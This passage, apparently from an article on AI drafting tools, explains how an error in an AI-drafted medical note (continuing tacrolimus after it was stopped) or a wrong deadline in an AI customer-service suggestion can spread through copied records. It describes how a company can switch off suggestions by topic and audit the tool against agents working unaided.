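The error may have spread beyond the original conversation. Staff and software copy, summarize and reuse medical notes after a clinician signs them (Klang, 2026). Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of the danger. She and a patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI-drafted note said to continue it. Another doctor who relied on that note could prescribe the drug again. In customer service, a wrong deadline may remain in a call summary or in the old chats that software uses to write new suggestions. The company has to correct those copies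 as well as the help page, or the error may come back.

While it investigates, the company can switch off suggestions about return deadlines and leave the rest running. One wrong answer about a car-seat recall should be enough to switch off suggestions on that topic. Before withdrawing the whole tool because of its error rate, the company needs to compare it with agents working unaided. It can do this by hiding suggestions for a small random share of messages and auditing those replies to the same standard as the others, although detecting a small difference will take a very large audit.
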